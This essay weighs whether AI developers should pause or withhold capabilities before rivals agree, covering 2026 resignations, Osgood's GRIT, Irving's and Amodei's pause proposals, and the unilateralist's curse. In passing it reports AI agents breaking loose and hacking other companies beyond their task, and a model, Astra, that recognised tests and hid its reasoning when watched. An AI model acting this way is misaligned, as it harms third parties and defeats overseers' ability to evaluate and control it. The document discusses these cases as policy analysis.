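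In his resignation posts, Coxon didn't ask Anthropic to stop alone. He called for different conditions, was optimistic about agreements between American companies, and said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Zvi wants a global pause and welcomes people who quit in the meantime. He denies Alexander's claim that people in their circles have reached a consensus for stopping unilaterally. He says that even a weak version of that position, which keeps some fallback, is a minority view, and that the full version is rare.

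### The resignations of 2026

Several AI company employees quit on their own in 2026, which gives some evidence about whether personal sacrifice persuades people. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left early in the year with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, he didn't give a specific reason for leaving, though he wrote that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions.

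Coxon was much more explicit. On 8 September he announced his resignation after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he called entering the race "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (its internal chat). International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he at first decided only to leave, thinking "I can't be part of this anymore", and that the campaign came later. That initial reason is close to Williams's argument from integrity.

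Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic stock by leaving after four months, since employees had to stay six before any of it vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. Zvi later noted that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity, presumably from his time at OpenAI. Coxon's criticism was narrower than the headlines suggested. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared what it would do as the pressure grew.

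Robert O'Callahan left Google after Coxon's resignation. His team at Google DeepMind was working on chips to make AI much faster and cheaper. "AI is already progressing too fast, so I had to quit," he wrote in a message that Zvi reproduces.

Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put the audience for Coxon's posts at 100 million people. Mint counted more than 125 million views, though that doesn't mean as many readers. The posts also seem to have had a political effect. Elmore took volunteers to meet congressional staff about four days after the posts and found the offices far more receptive than before. Shapira says that staff who had earlier dismissed a treaty were soon asking how much money the US AI Safety Institute should get. Soares told the magazine Intelligencer that about six members of Congress came by with questions during a meeting planned with only one.

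All three of these witnesses campaign against superintelligence, so they may mostly notice and report the encouraging meetings. This objection applies less to the polling. David Shor, a pollster whom Zvi quotes, found that AI's importance to voters had grown as much in one week that autumn as in the previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. Shor's figures don't separate the effect of Coxon's posts from that of other news.

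It is reasonable to credit Coxon with some of the attention that followed the resignation, but nobody can say how much would have come anyway, because there was plenty of other news. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking the book's first anniversary, recount how OpenAI's agents began breaking loose in May and were hacking other companies by July. In August the public learned that the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face was worse than OpenAI had first implied. Zvi thinks the attack sped up the change in opinion and Coxon's resignation gave it the final push. Elmore likewise compares the resignation to the last bit of heat that makes water boil.

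Earlier warnings also suggest that quitting doesn't usually have this effect. Fortune (2026) counts Coxon's as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated departure or mass statement since 2023, and stresses that current Anthropic researchers publicly backed him. Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here", and Joe Benton called his account "broadly accurate". A good part of Coxon's credibility therefore came from people who had stayed. Their posts are also evidence against Zvi's suggestion that the most worried employees constantly feel they must resign to talk, at least at Anthropic.

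There is less evidence of an effect on the companies. Amodei called for slower progress days after the resignation, but in the passage rahulxyz quotes, he doesn't mention Coxon, and his first concern is that AI had begun to speed up its own development around the summer. rahulxyz adds that OpenAI and Anthropic released further models within weeks.

The main objection to these resignations is that they leave less careful people in charge. If the company replaces worried researchers with people who aren't worried, fewer people inside will object to a reckless decision. This is a serious loss when the person leaving works on safety, as Sharma did. It is a smaller loss with Coxon and O'Callahan, whose work helped make AI more capable, though even a capabilities researcher can argue for caution. People are also bad at judging their own influence, and someone who stays to change a company may find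 after a few years that their own views have moved toward the company's.

Decker thinks companies will stop listening to campaigners who treat refusing to work for an AI company as a condition of being a decent person. Wiblin believes pressure works partly because companies fear their staff will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. The two claims are compatible if the pressure concerns particular decisions and companies can satisfy it by behaving better. A threat to leave gives a company little reason to change if nobody ever leaves, or if people would leave whatever it did.

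A company that stops training can keep its careful staff by moving them, as Irving proposes, to safety research or to improving existing products.

### If the rivals carry on

Alexander mainly objects that supporters of unilateral stopping have no plan for a race that continues without them. Pace quotes at length the comparisons he made in his reply to Vitalik. Alexander thinks war is evil, but he wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender or good arms manufacturers to stop supplying it. He wants nuclear disarmament by treaty, but he wouldn't ask one country to disarm while its enemies kept their weapons.

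Alexander's comparisons to arms for Ukraine and nuclear weapons don't fit his opponents' worry that developers will lose control of AI. Arms for Ukraine mainly endanger the invading army, but a misaligned superintelligence would endanger everyone, including its builders and the people they meant to protect. Nuclear weapons can deter an enemy without being fired, while a developer worried about losing control of its model faces danger as soon as it trains or runs the model. The comparisons work better if the main danger is that a hostile group will misuse AI it can control.

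Pace replies with comparisons in which the second racer is also a threat. In one, drug cartels plan to overthrow the government of Mexico, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. He asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens' militia or arrest it too. Most people would arrest it. But they would be judging as a government that has already stopped the worse group, while a company deciding whether to stop has rivals that are still working and that no government has stopped. The comparison is better evidence for what states should do to all developers than for what one developer should do alone. Pace's last example is closer to the company's actual choice. It describes an employee whose safety company starts building a doomsday device on the grounds that its people are more upstanding.

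Someone who thinks building is wrong in itself can reply to Alexander that a person who refuses to take part in a wrong doesn't normally need a plan for stopping everyone else. This answers the charge of hypocrisy well, but it doesn't help the people who would still be in danger. Most advocates of stopping also claim that stopping would make those people safer, so they need some view about what would happen after a company stopped.

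Zvi accepts that extreme forms of unilateral stopping could damage the fallback, but he tentatively expects reasonable forms to help it on balance. He also doubts that companies have as much to lose by stopping as Alexander thinks. They plan to have AI systems do much of the remaining alignment research, and he writes that they may not be competent enough to carry this out. Even if they succeeded, their current plans for using the resulting AIs could still end in disaster. A company loses less by stopping if the fallback is weak. Zvi isn't certain that it is, and says alignment could turn out to be difficult but "super doable".

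A company that stops until its models are safe would also need to know when to start again. Decker argues that nobody will ever be able to prove that an AI isn't secretly scheming, so a pause that waits for proof would be permanent. The objection works against anyone who demands certainty. But Decker also compares alignment to language. People can't prove that they understand one another, he says, yet they communicate well enough. If the comparison holds, a company could set a standard of evidence short of proof and resume once it met it.

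### Suppliers and users

If a developer must stop regardless of what its rivals do, the people who sell it chips or pay for its models may have to stop too. Alexander raised the comparison with users as a problem for his opponents. Zvi was appalled by it and sees a clear moral difference between working to develop something that might kill everyone and the small economic effect of using an existing model.

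An AI company's managers have a stricter duty than its subscribers because they have much more control over the danger. The small effect of one subscription doesn't establish that difference, since Glover's bandits, who each take only one bean from each victim, could offer the same excuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a subscriber pays $240 a year to a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, or about one part in 200 million. If the company imposes a 2% risk of killing eight billion people, the expected toll is 160 million deaths, and the subscriber's proportional share is nearly one death. This greatly overstates what a subscriber causes, since investors, engineers and chipmakers also contribute, and the managers choose how to spend the money. It still suggests that users can't dismiss the question of their own responsibility just because their bills are small.

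A supplier's position is closer to a developer's. O'Callahan didn't train models, but faster chips would have helped others to train them. How much a supplier could achieve by stopping depends on how easily customers could replace it. A firm that sells ordinary office software to a developer would change almost nothing by stopping, but a company that makes advanced chips for several developers could slow all of them. The argument from consequences may therefore be stronger for the chip company than for any single developer.

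## The case for pausing first, for a limited time, and inviting others to follow

The developer with the worrying test results has a four-month lead, so it could stop training for six weeks and still be ahead. It could tell its rivals in advance when the pause will start, which work it will stop, and what it wants them to do in return. It would extend the pause if they did it, and otherwise resume training with about two and a half months of its lead left.

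A time-limited pause lets a company test whether rivals will follow without risking its whole competitive position. The company still has to give something up before it knows whether they will, and its rivals have to believe that the pause is real.

### Osgood's plan for the Cold War

The psychologist Charles Osgood worked out the classic version of this idea in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. American and Soviet negotiators had been discussing disarmament for years with little progress, partly because each government suspected that the other's offers were tricks. Osgood thought that neither could talk the other out of this suspicion, so one would have to act first. He called his method graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT.

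1. One side announces that it is starting a deliberate policy of reducing tension, so that the opponent doesn't mistake its first concession for weakness or an accident.
2. It names a particular concession and a date. The concession should reduce a threat that the opponent cares about, and the opponent should be able to check it. It must not leave the side that makes it unable to defend itself.
3. It publicly invites the opponent to respond. The response need not be the same as the concession.
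4. It makes the concession on the stated date, whether or not the opponent has promised anything.
5. It keeps making small concessions of different kinds for a considerable time, even if the first ones get no answer.
6. If the opponent responds, the next concession can be larger. If the opponent tries to take advantage, the first side resists just enough to restore the earlier position and then returns to the policy.

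Osgood's plan gives a suspicious opponent more time to see a pattern than tit for tat, in which each player copies the other's last move. Two players using tit for tat can get stuck in retaliation after one misunderstanding.

In 1978, the psychologist Svenn Lindskold reviewed the laboratory research and found general support for Osgood's rules. People playing simple games tended to cooperate more with a partner who announced an intention to cooperate and then kept to it. The stakes were small, so these experiments are only weak evidence about companies with billions of dollars to lose.

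Osgood thought the United States could be patient because it had nuclear weapons. As long as it could retaliate after any attack, it could give up something minor without risking defeat. An AI company has only its lead to protect it, and each pause shortens that lead. If the developer in the example paused for six weeks twice and nobody responded, it would have about five weeks of its lead left, and a third pause would put it behind. So it can make far fewer unanswered concessions than Osgood had in mind.

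### Irving's version for an AI company

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, described a similar pause on 3 November 2026. He was answering Alexander's "Against SURA", which he thinks attacks a weak version of unilateral pausing.

In Irving's version, a frontier developer announces that it has stopped research on capabilities. The pause might cover only its frontier training runs, or also smaller experiments meant to make models more capable. The company defines the pause to suit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than finding a definition that suits every company. It offers to work with other companies and governments to strengthen the definition and make it more compatible with what they do. Its capabilities researchers move to alignment or product work, and the company resumes training if others don't pause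 in response.

A company that follows this plan keeps its careful staff and its income, and it knows what it will do if the race continues. Alexander thinks these are the main things that advocates of unilateral stopping neglect. But product work can also make models more capable. If engineers make a coding assistant more reliable for customers, the assistant probably gets better at AI research too. A company that writes its own definition of product work could include this work and continue it.

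Whether a short pause is better than an open-ended stop depends on how quickly the benefits and drawbacks grow with its length. Under the first set of invented numbers used earlier for Alexander's argument, a stop that made a global pause five percentage points likelier was worthwhile unless it cut the fallback's success rate by more than about 1.3 points. If a six-week pause raised the chance of a global pause by only one point, the limit would be about a quarter of a point. The ratio is nearly the same, so a pause isn't better just because it is short.

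A short pause is better than a long one if shortening the pause reduces the harm from pausing by more than it reduces the chance of persuading others to follow. There is some reason to expect this, since a company with a four-month lead would still be ahead after a six-week pause but well behind after a year-long one. However, rivals might treat a six-week pause as an ordinary delay and learn nothing from it.

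Irving also thinks Alexander makes the game theory look too simple. Irving argues that a company's promise to pause if everyone else does isn't strictly easier to get than a pause on its own, even though the company would seem to give up less. To keep the promise, it would have to act on ambiguous evidence about other companies, which companies don't usually do. Suppose one rival says it has stopped frontier training, but a former employee says it is still running large experiments. Another rival has said nothing, but doesn't seem to have started a run for two months. A company that had promised to pause when the others did would have to decide whether these rivals had paused, a judgment it wouldn't need to make if it paused first.

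A company that pauses first still has to decide whether anyone has followed, and the evidence may be unclear. It may resume just as a rival is slowing down if it treats unclear evidence as a refusal, but if it assumes the rival has agreed, the rival can keep it waiting with vague promises. The company is still somewhat better placed than one that never stopped, because its rivals have seen it act and it has already worked out what a pause means in practice.

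### Amodei's two essays

Amodei also came to accept some slowing before others agreed. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that unilateral slowdowns could backfire if less cautious developers kept advancing (*Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development*, The Irish Times, 2026). By the end of November, Anthropic had postponed a training run on its own.

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" in between, on 12 September. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, explains that two developments had hardened his view. Companies were increasingly using AI to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in ways that went beyond their assigned task. He warned that within six to twelve months, more powerful misaligned agents might build lasting botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.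 He thought companies could greatly reduce the risk by working on alignment if slowing down gave them even one or two more years before models became critically capable.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, who would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process and the finished models. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that he wanted the United States to keep its export controls during that effort.

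The first step is fairly close to Osgood's method. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone, made clear that it expected other frontier developers to do the same, and gave up very little of its lead. The commitment also makes later concessions easier to check. OpenAI soon promised to admit evaluators too, as Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

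In Part 2, published on 30 November, Amodei turned to what a US law should require of companies at or near the frontier. It should have at least five elements:

- Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks at the start of training, at the start of internal use and at release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
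- All frontier developers would have to admit embedded evaluators. Amodei compares this with the way governments supervise banks.
- The wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help improve its successor would not apply to safety work, and a qualified agency could lengthen it.
- Regulators could stop a company from training or deploying a model above a given level of capability if its safety and security had not kept up. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. He would leave the thresholds to a qualified agency and proposes no values himself.

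Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with that law. thezvi agrees with him on both but doubts that the risk reports would have much force. He can't see how to specify a report that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game if they wanted to.

Amodei argues that one company that ignores voluntary standards could endanger everyone, so he wants a law that lets the government compel the companies that don't follow. Osgood had no such option, since no authority stood above the two superpowers. Even if no rival responds, a company can make a concession partly to show lawmakers that the rule it wants is practical. Anthropic's fourteen-day wait is an example. According to Mynavi News, Amodei sees it as a first step toward the longer wait he wants Congress to impose.

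### What Anthropic did during its delay

Anthropic postponed its pretraining run from November to January to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had caused the delay. In UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he acknowledges that smaller-scale research continued and will make up for some of the lost time, but far from all of it.

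Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). It is moving more than 100 others, including leaders of capabilities work. It now requires staff to train and run especially sensitive models on computing clusters that few people can access, and it is replacing outside software with its own where it can. Diario TI reports that the company also found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. If Anthropic decides in January that its safety and security still aren't good enough, it will postpone the run again.

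Anthropic's delay looks a lot like the smaller of Irving's two pauses. In both, frontier pretraining stops for a while, small experiments continue, and some capabilities staff move to alignment. But under Irving's proposal, the company resumes if nobody follows. Anthropic resumes when it is satisfied with its own preparations, so its plan would not require it to wait longer even if every rival stopped in December.

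Anthropic also didn't clearly ask its rivals for anything in return. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reproduces a post in which Amodei hoped the company's steps would be "useful to others". A rival reading this wouldn't know whether Anthropic wanted it to delay its next run, move staff, or take no action. Rivals also can't tell whether Amodei would welcome a full pause, since he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties, and presumes he wouldn't.

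Amodei calls his theory of why other companies follow the "race to the top": one company sets an example, and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy it. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei says he asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. thezvi likes this but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. The mechanism also works better for cheap practices than for expensive ones. A company can attract recruits by publishing a risk report at little cost, but if it delays its next model, it may lose customers and some of the revenue that pays those recruits.

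Competition law may be another reason for vagueness. In 2006, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, which printed newspaper coupon inserts, of inviting its only rival to collude. On a public call with investors, Valassis's chief executive had said the company would stop its price war, watch how the rival responded, and resume cutting prices if the rival didn't cooperate. This plan was close to Osgood's method, apart from its purpose. Valassis settled the case. A safety pause has a much better justification than a price rise, but a company that publicly offered to hold back its next model for as long as its competitors did the same would take some legal risk. Amodei acknowledged in his first essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

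Anthropic didn't ask for a specific response or tie the length of its delay to one, so the episode is a poor test of Osgood's idea. If no rival postpones a training run, that will be weak evidence of how rivals would react to a clear invitation.

### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

OpenAI made a different kind of promise in its April 2018 Charter. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and worried that the last stage of building it would become a race with no time for safety. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

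In this arrangement, a company that is behind stops and helps the leader, so the leader doesn't have to give up any of its lead. Suppose the second company is four months behind the leader and the third is seven months behind. If the second company stops, the leader's margin grows from four months to seven, and it can use the extra time to be careful. If the leader pauses alone, its margin shrinks.

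OpenAI's promise is hard to apply. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is close to AGI and shares its concern for safety, and companies in a close race seldom trust each other enough to reach that conclusion. OpenAI also didn't say how it would start competing again if it had misjudged the leader, which it would already have helped by then. A company that tries a six-week pause can more easily reverse course if the pause proves to be a mistake.

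### Whether a short delay proves anything

Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic's delay was too small a sacrifice to prove much. The delay lasted six weeks, whereas Anthropic had held Mythos back for about four months earlier in the year. It kept selling its products, and it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. The blogger admits that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise the essay caused, but investors clearly didn't treat the delay as a disaster.

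A sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company wouldn't make it. If Anthropic gained as much in reputation as it lost in time, a company that cared only about profit might have done the same. Still, the delay took at least some research time, unlike the company's talk in June of keeping the option to pause. Gary Marcus described that talk as "cost-free" rhetoric in *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*.

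A six-week pause may also give up more progress than it once would have. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Tech Trenches, it found that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At that rate, stopping all of Anthropic's progress for six weeks would have lost as much as stopping it for about twelve weeks at the earlier rate (eight to eighteen, given METR's range). The actual loss is smaller because small-scale research continued.

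How much of its lead a company loses by pausing also depends on which rivals it fears. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and copy methods that American companies have already proven. If all the US developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy, so the American lead would shrink by less than the length of the delay. This doesn't help Anthropic much if it pauses alone, because Chinese developers can still learn from OpenAI and Google.

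Osgood probably would not have minded that a first concession gave up little. He expected opponents to dismiss one small step, so he wanted a series of them under a policy announced at the start. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a related complaint in Fortune (2026), calling the companies' temporary slowdowns that summer a good first step but wanting "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Anthropic has since added steps, but Amodei presents them as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so rivals can't easily predict what comes next.

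In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argues for a much larger first step. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far more than America's lead over China allows. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. China would find this much harder to dismiss than one company's six-week pause. But it requires government action, because no company can pause a whole country's research.

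### Checking the pause

The October prospectus makes it fairly credible that Anthropic moved something. But a rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know how much it moved, and a delay is particularly hard to measure because it is the difference between what was planned and what happened. A company whose chips arrived late can call the resulting delay a safety pause.

METR's stay ended on 29 October, before the month in which pretraining was due to start, and Tech Trenches says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Before pausing, a company that wanted rivals to believe in the pause could instead give an embedded evaluator its training schedule and a list of the chips set aside for the run. During the pause, the evaluator could check how those chips were being used and publicly confirm, without revealing the model's design, that no large run had started.

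Moving staff is also easier to verify than moving a date. More than a hundred engineers know whether they have been reassigned, and some will talk to friends at other companies. They can't all return to their old projects overnight, so reversing the decision would take the company some time. In these respects, Irving's pause, which redirects capabilities researchers, is more credible than a delay that only changes a date.

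### Deciding when to resume

Any company that can end its own pause may end it too soon. Tech Trenches makes this objection to Anthropic, saying that the pause lasts until the company is satisfied and that the company decides what satisfied means. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, but thezvi finds no explanation of how the company would reach that conclusion.

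OpenAI's pause with Astra gave the company time to learn about the model but didn't bind it to act on what it learned, which gives some reason to worry. As Rodriguez tells it, OpenAI found that Astra was extremely good at hacking and paused its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and do more safety tests. The testers found that, about half the time, Astra recognised that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

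A company can reduce this danger by writing down in advance what evidence would let it resume and asking an outsider to judge whether it has that evidence. It would need separate tests for its own safeguards and its rivals' response. Irving's plan is mainly about the rivals' response. If a company stopped because its safeguards were inadequate, and nobody followed, the safeguards would still be inadequate when it resumed. Its reason for resuming would be the argument for staying in the race, and a pause only delays having to decide whether that argument is right.

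Rivals can also exploit a known end date. A rival that would prefer a mutual pause has good reason to join before the offer expires, but one that only wants to win can keep training for six weeks until it does. Osgood's answer was to keep making offers, which a company with a short lead can do only a few times. Lifland would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race whatever happened. Even then, he would have the United States go as slowly as it could without losing. A company could follow the same rule by resuming on a slower schedule than before, which would preserve some of the benefit and leave its offer open.

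Even a pause that nobody joins leaves a public record. If the developer in the example made a clear offer that its rivals could accept without losing much, and they turned it down, lawmakers would have better evidence that voluntary restraint doesn't work. The developer could also use the refusal to excuse whatever it did afterwards.

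## Whether to release a capability before others have agreed

Suppose the developer with the worrying test results has now trained its model. The model can break into computer networks, as expected from the tests, and it writes software better than anything on the market. The company has to decide whether to let customers use it. Waiting for agreement now means withholding the model, so waiting appeals mostly to people who worry about the danger.

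### Why the most optimistic company decides for everyone

Suppose five companies have models with the same capability and any of them can release it. If four think a release is too dangerous and the fifth disagrees, the public gets the capability anyway. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They compare it with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who has most overestimated the item's value.

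The curse doesn't depend on greed. Bostrom and colleagues assume that every actor wants only the common good, and that errors are as likely to be too gloomy as too hopeful. Let p be the chance that an actor wrongly judges a harmful release to be beneficial, and N the number of actors. If their errors are independent, the chance that all of them judge correctly is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one wrong release is:

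P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If five firms decide independently and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a release safe, the chance that at least one makes that mistake is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. With ten such firms, it is about 65%.

Real companies' errors are unlikely to be independent, because their researchers read the same papers and run similar tests. Suppose each of the five firms still has a 10% chance of error, but about half of that comes from a test they all use. The test has a 5% chance of misleading all five, and when it doesn't, each firm errs independently about 5.3% of the time. The chance of at least one wrong release then falls to about 28%. If the firms always make the same mistakes, it falls to 10%, the same as for a single firm.

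Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also make consulting other companies less useful. The table shows the same example if a release needs approval from at least three of the five firms.

| Source of each firm's 10% chance of error | Chance of a wrong release if each firm decides alone | Chance if a majority must approve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entirely independent | 41% | 0.9% |
| About half shared | 28% | 5% |
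| Entirely shared | 10% | 10% |

Companies also make money from releases, which biases them all in favour of release. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, notes that a general bias towards optimism can make even a single actor likely to go wrong. A company can't correct for this bias by asking rivals that share it.

The argument applies better to publishing a model's weights than to running the model on the developer's own servers. Bostrom and colleagues assume that a release has the same value whoever makes it. That is roughly true of published weights, but less true of a hosted model, because one company may have much better safeguards than another and the developer can switch the model off. They think the unilateralist's curse is milder when an actor can undo its decision, though the harm may come before anyone notices the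 mistake.

Timing also affects how much a developer can infer from its rivals' restraint. If four companies have had a similar model for months and all have held it back, a fifth that wants to release its own has good reason to doubt its judgment. A developer with a four-month lead can learn little from the fact that no rival has released such a model, because none has had one to judge yet.

### Correcting for the curse

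Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which an actor in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's tendency to act too often. They describe three ways to do this.

The actors can share their evidence and reasoning before deciding. This may settle the disagreement, but it takes time, and the evidence is sometimes dangerous to share. A company that explained to its rivals exactly how its model breaks into networks would already have released part of the capability.

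An actor can also correct its own estimate without talking to anyone. It asks how good the release would be if its estimate were the highest in the group, since only then does its decision change the outcome. In the paper's worked example, both the true values and the errors follow a standard bell curve. An actor on its own should go ahead if its estimate is above zero. With two actors, each should require at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with four, at least 1. Few companies could put numbers like these on a release, but companies could still demand stronger evidence when more rivals have the same capability.

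The last method is for each actor to defer to the group, even if they still disagree with its decision. The group might follow existing laws or customs, or hold a majority vote. If a vote is impractical, each actor can estimate how it would have gone and act on that. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the group's bias, although anyone is unlikely to adopt it.

None of these methods requires a treaty or unanimous consent. A company that accepts the argument should consult others and hold itself to a higher standard of evidence, but it may then release the model even if some rivals still object. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an online reply to the paper, argues that people wrongly treat the unilateralist's curse as a flaw in collective action that affects any group of agents, however they reason.

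Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks existing institutions often deal with the problem. In his example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. He thinks the curse matters most where no such protection exists, as with small risks of enormous harm, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he expected future AI to fit all three descriptions. In 2026, the closest thing to a drug trial between a finished model and the public was still testing that companies agreed to or a government improvised.

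### Whose agreement would count

The argument from consent also applies to releases. If criminals use a released model to shut down a hospital, they harm patients, most of whom never agreed to the company's terms of service.

An agreement between frontier developers wouldn't provide this consent. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of three actors who could each do something that affects millions of people. Two of the three are in favour, while nearly everyone else is against. They write that it seems morally better to count everyone affected. They also point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who thought the capability too dangerous to develop. A company that had decided years ago not to build models that can hack would have no say in whether others released them.

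A pact could make things worse. In the 2013 version of "The Unilateralist's Curse", Bostrom and colleagues warned that conformity might help already powerful groups coordinate, and compared this to a cartel of mafia bosses that society would rather see fall apart. If five developers had to approve one another's releases, they could block releases to protect their prices.

A treaty between states would come closer to public consent, though many governments don't represent their people well. No such treaty exists, and no international body has the authority to approve a model on everyone's behalf. If a company needed such approval, it could never release anything that put outsiders at risk, including products that most of them would want. The argument from consent is therefore a better reason to reduce the risk to outsiders and listen to their governments than to wait for approval before a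 release.

### Mythos Preview and the head start for defenders

Anthropic faced much of this problem with Claude Mythos Preview, which it called too dangerous for the public. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, a plan to give the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and said the model could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled human researchers. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and CrowdStrike among the partners.

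Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and about fifty partners had used the model to find more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. The company wrote that the slow part of the work had shifted from finding flaws to checking, reporting and patching them. On 2 June it extended the project to about 150 more organisations, after several weeks of work with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

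The best argument for some early release is that it lets defenders fix flaws before attackers can use them. If rivals are a few months behind, someone will probably have a similar model before long. If Anthropic had waited for its competitors or for a treaty before showing the model to anyone, those flaws would have stayed in the software. But attackers would have started looking for flaws on the same day as defenders if the company had released the model to everyone in April.

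The count of ten thousand flaws comes from Anthropic, and a known flaw is still dangerous until somebody patches it. If patching is the slow part, a longer head start would help more than a longer list of flaws. An unauthorised group also gained access on the first day. Anthropic chose which defenders got access. A small hospital that writes some of its own software benefits when Apple or Cisco patches a product it uses, but it can't scan its own code.

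Anthropic made this decision without an agreement between developers and still avoided the worst result of the curse, in which the most optimistic actor gives everyone the capability. It was the first to announce such a model and was fairly pessimistic about it. The project doesn't show what would have happened if a more confident company had been first.

### The case for releasing without agreement

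A model that can hack can usually do many other things, and people go without all of them while a company waits for agreement. Programmers write worse software, for example, and researchers lack a better assistant. But the company may be able to withhold only the dangerous capability and release the rest. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that blocked dangerous cybersecurity requests. If such safeguards work, the public loses only the legitimate uses of the dangerous capability while the company waits.

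Companies also learn from release. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that it set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them still wouldn't reach anything dangerous. Only real users could show how annoying this would be, and many complained. Users also try tricks that testers haven't thought of. However, a company learns from customers after exposing them and others to the risk, so this argument for release is much stronger when a model's likely failures are small.

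A requirement to wait for agreement can also give the most reluctant party a veto. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. If five firms must all approve a release that is in fact safe, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there is a 41% chance that at least one blocks it. Their examples include the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. A developer's rivals would also have a competitive reason to object, because a company four months behind gains if the leader has to wait that long. Under a majority vote, no single company could block the release, but three trailing companies could still outvote the leader.

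*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another online reply, argues from history that people who act alone have usually done good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the record may not favour their principle. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. But people may remember the successes better than the failures. The clearest failure Bostrom and colleagues describe is that of Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859, saying that a few could do little harm, and they became the country's most hated pest.

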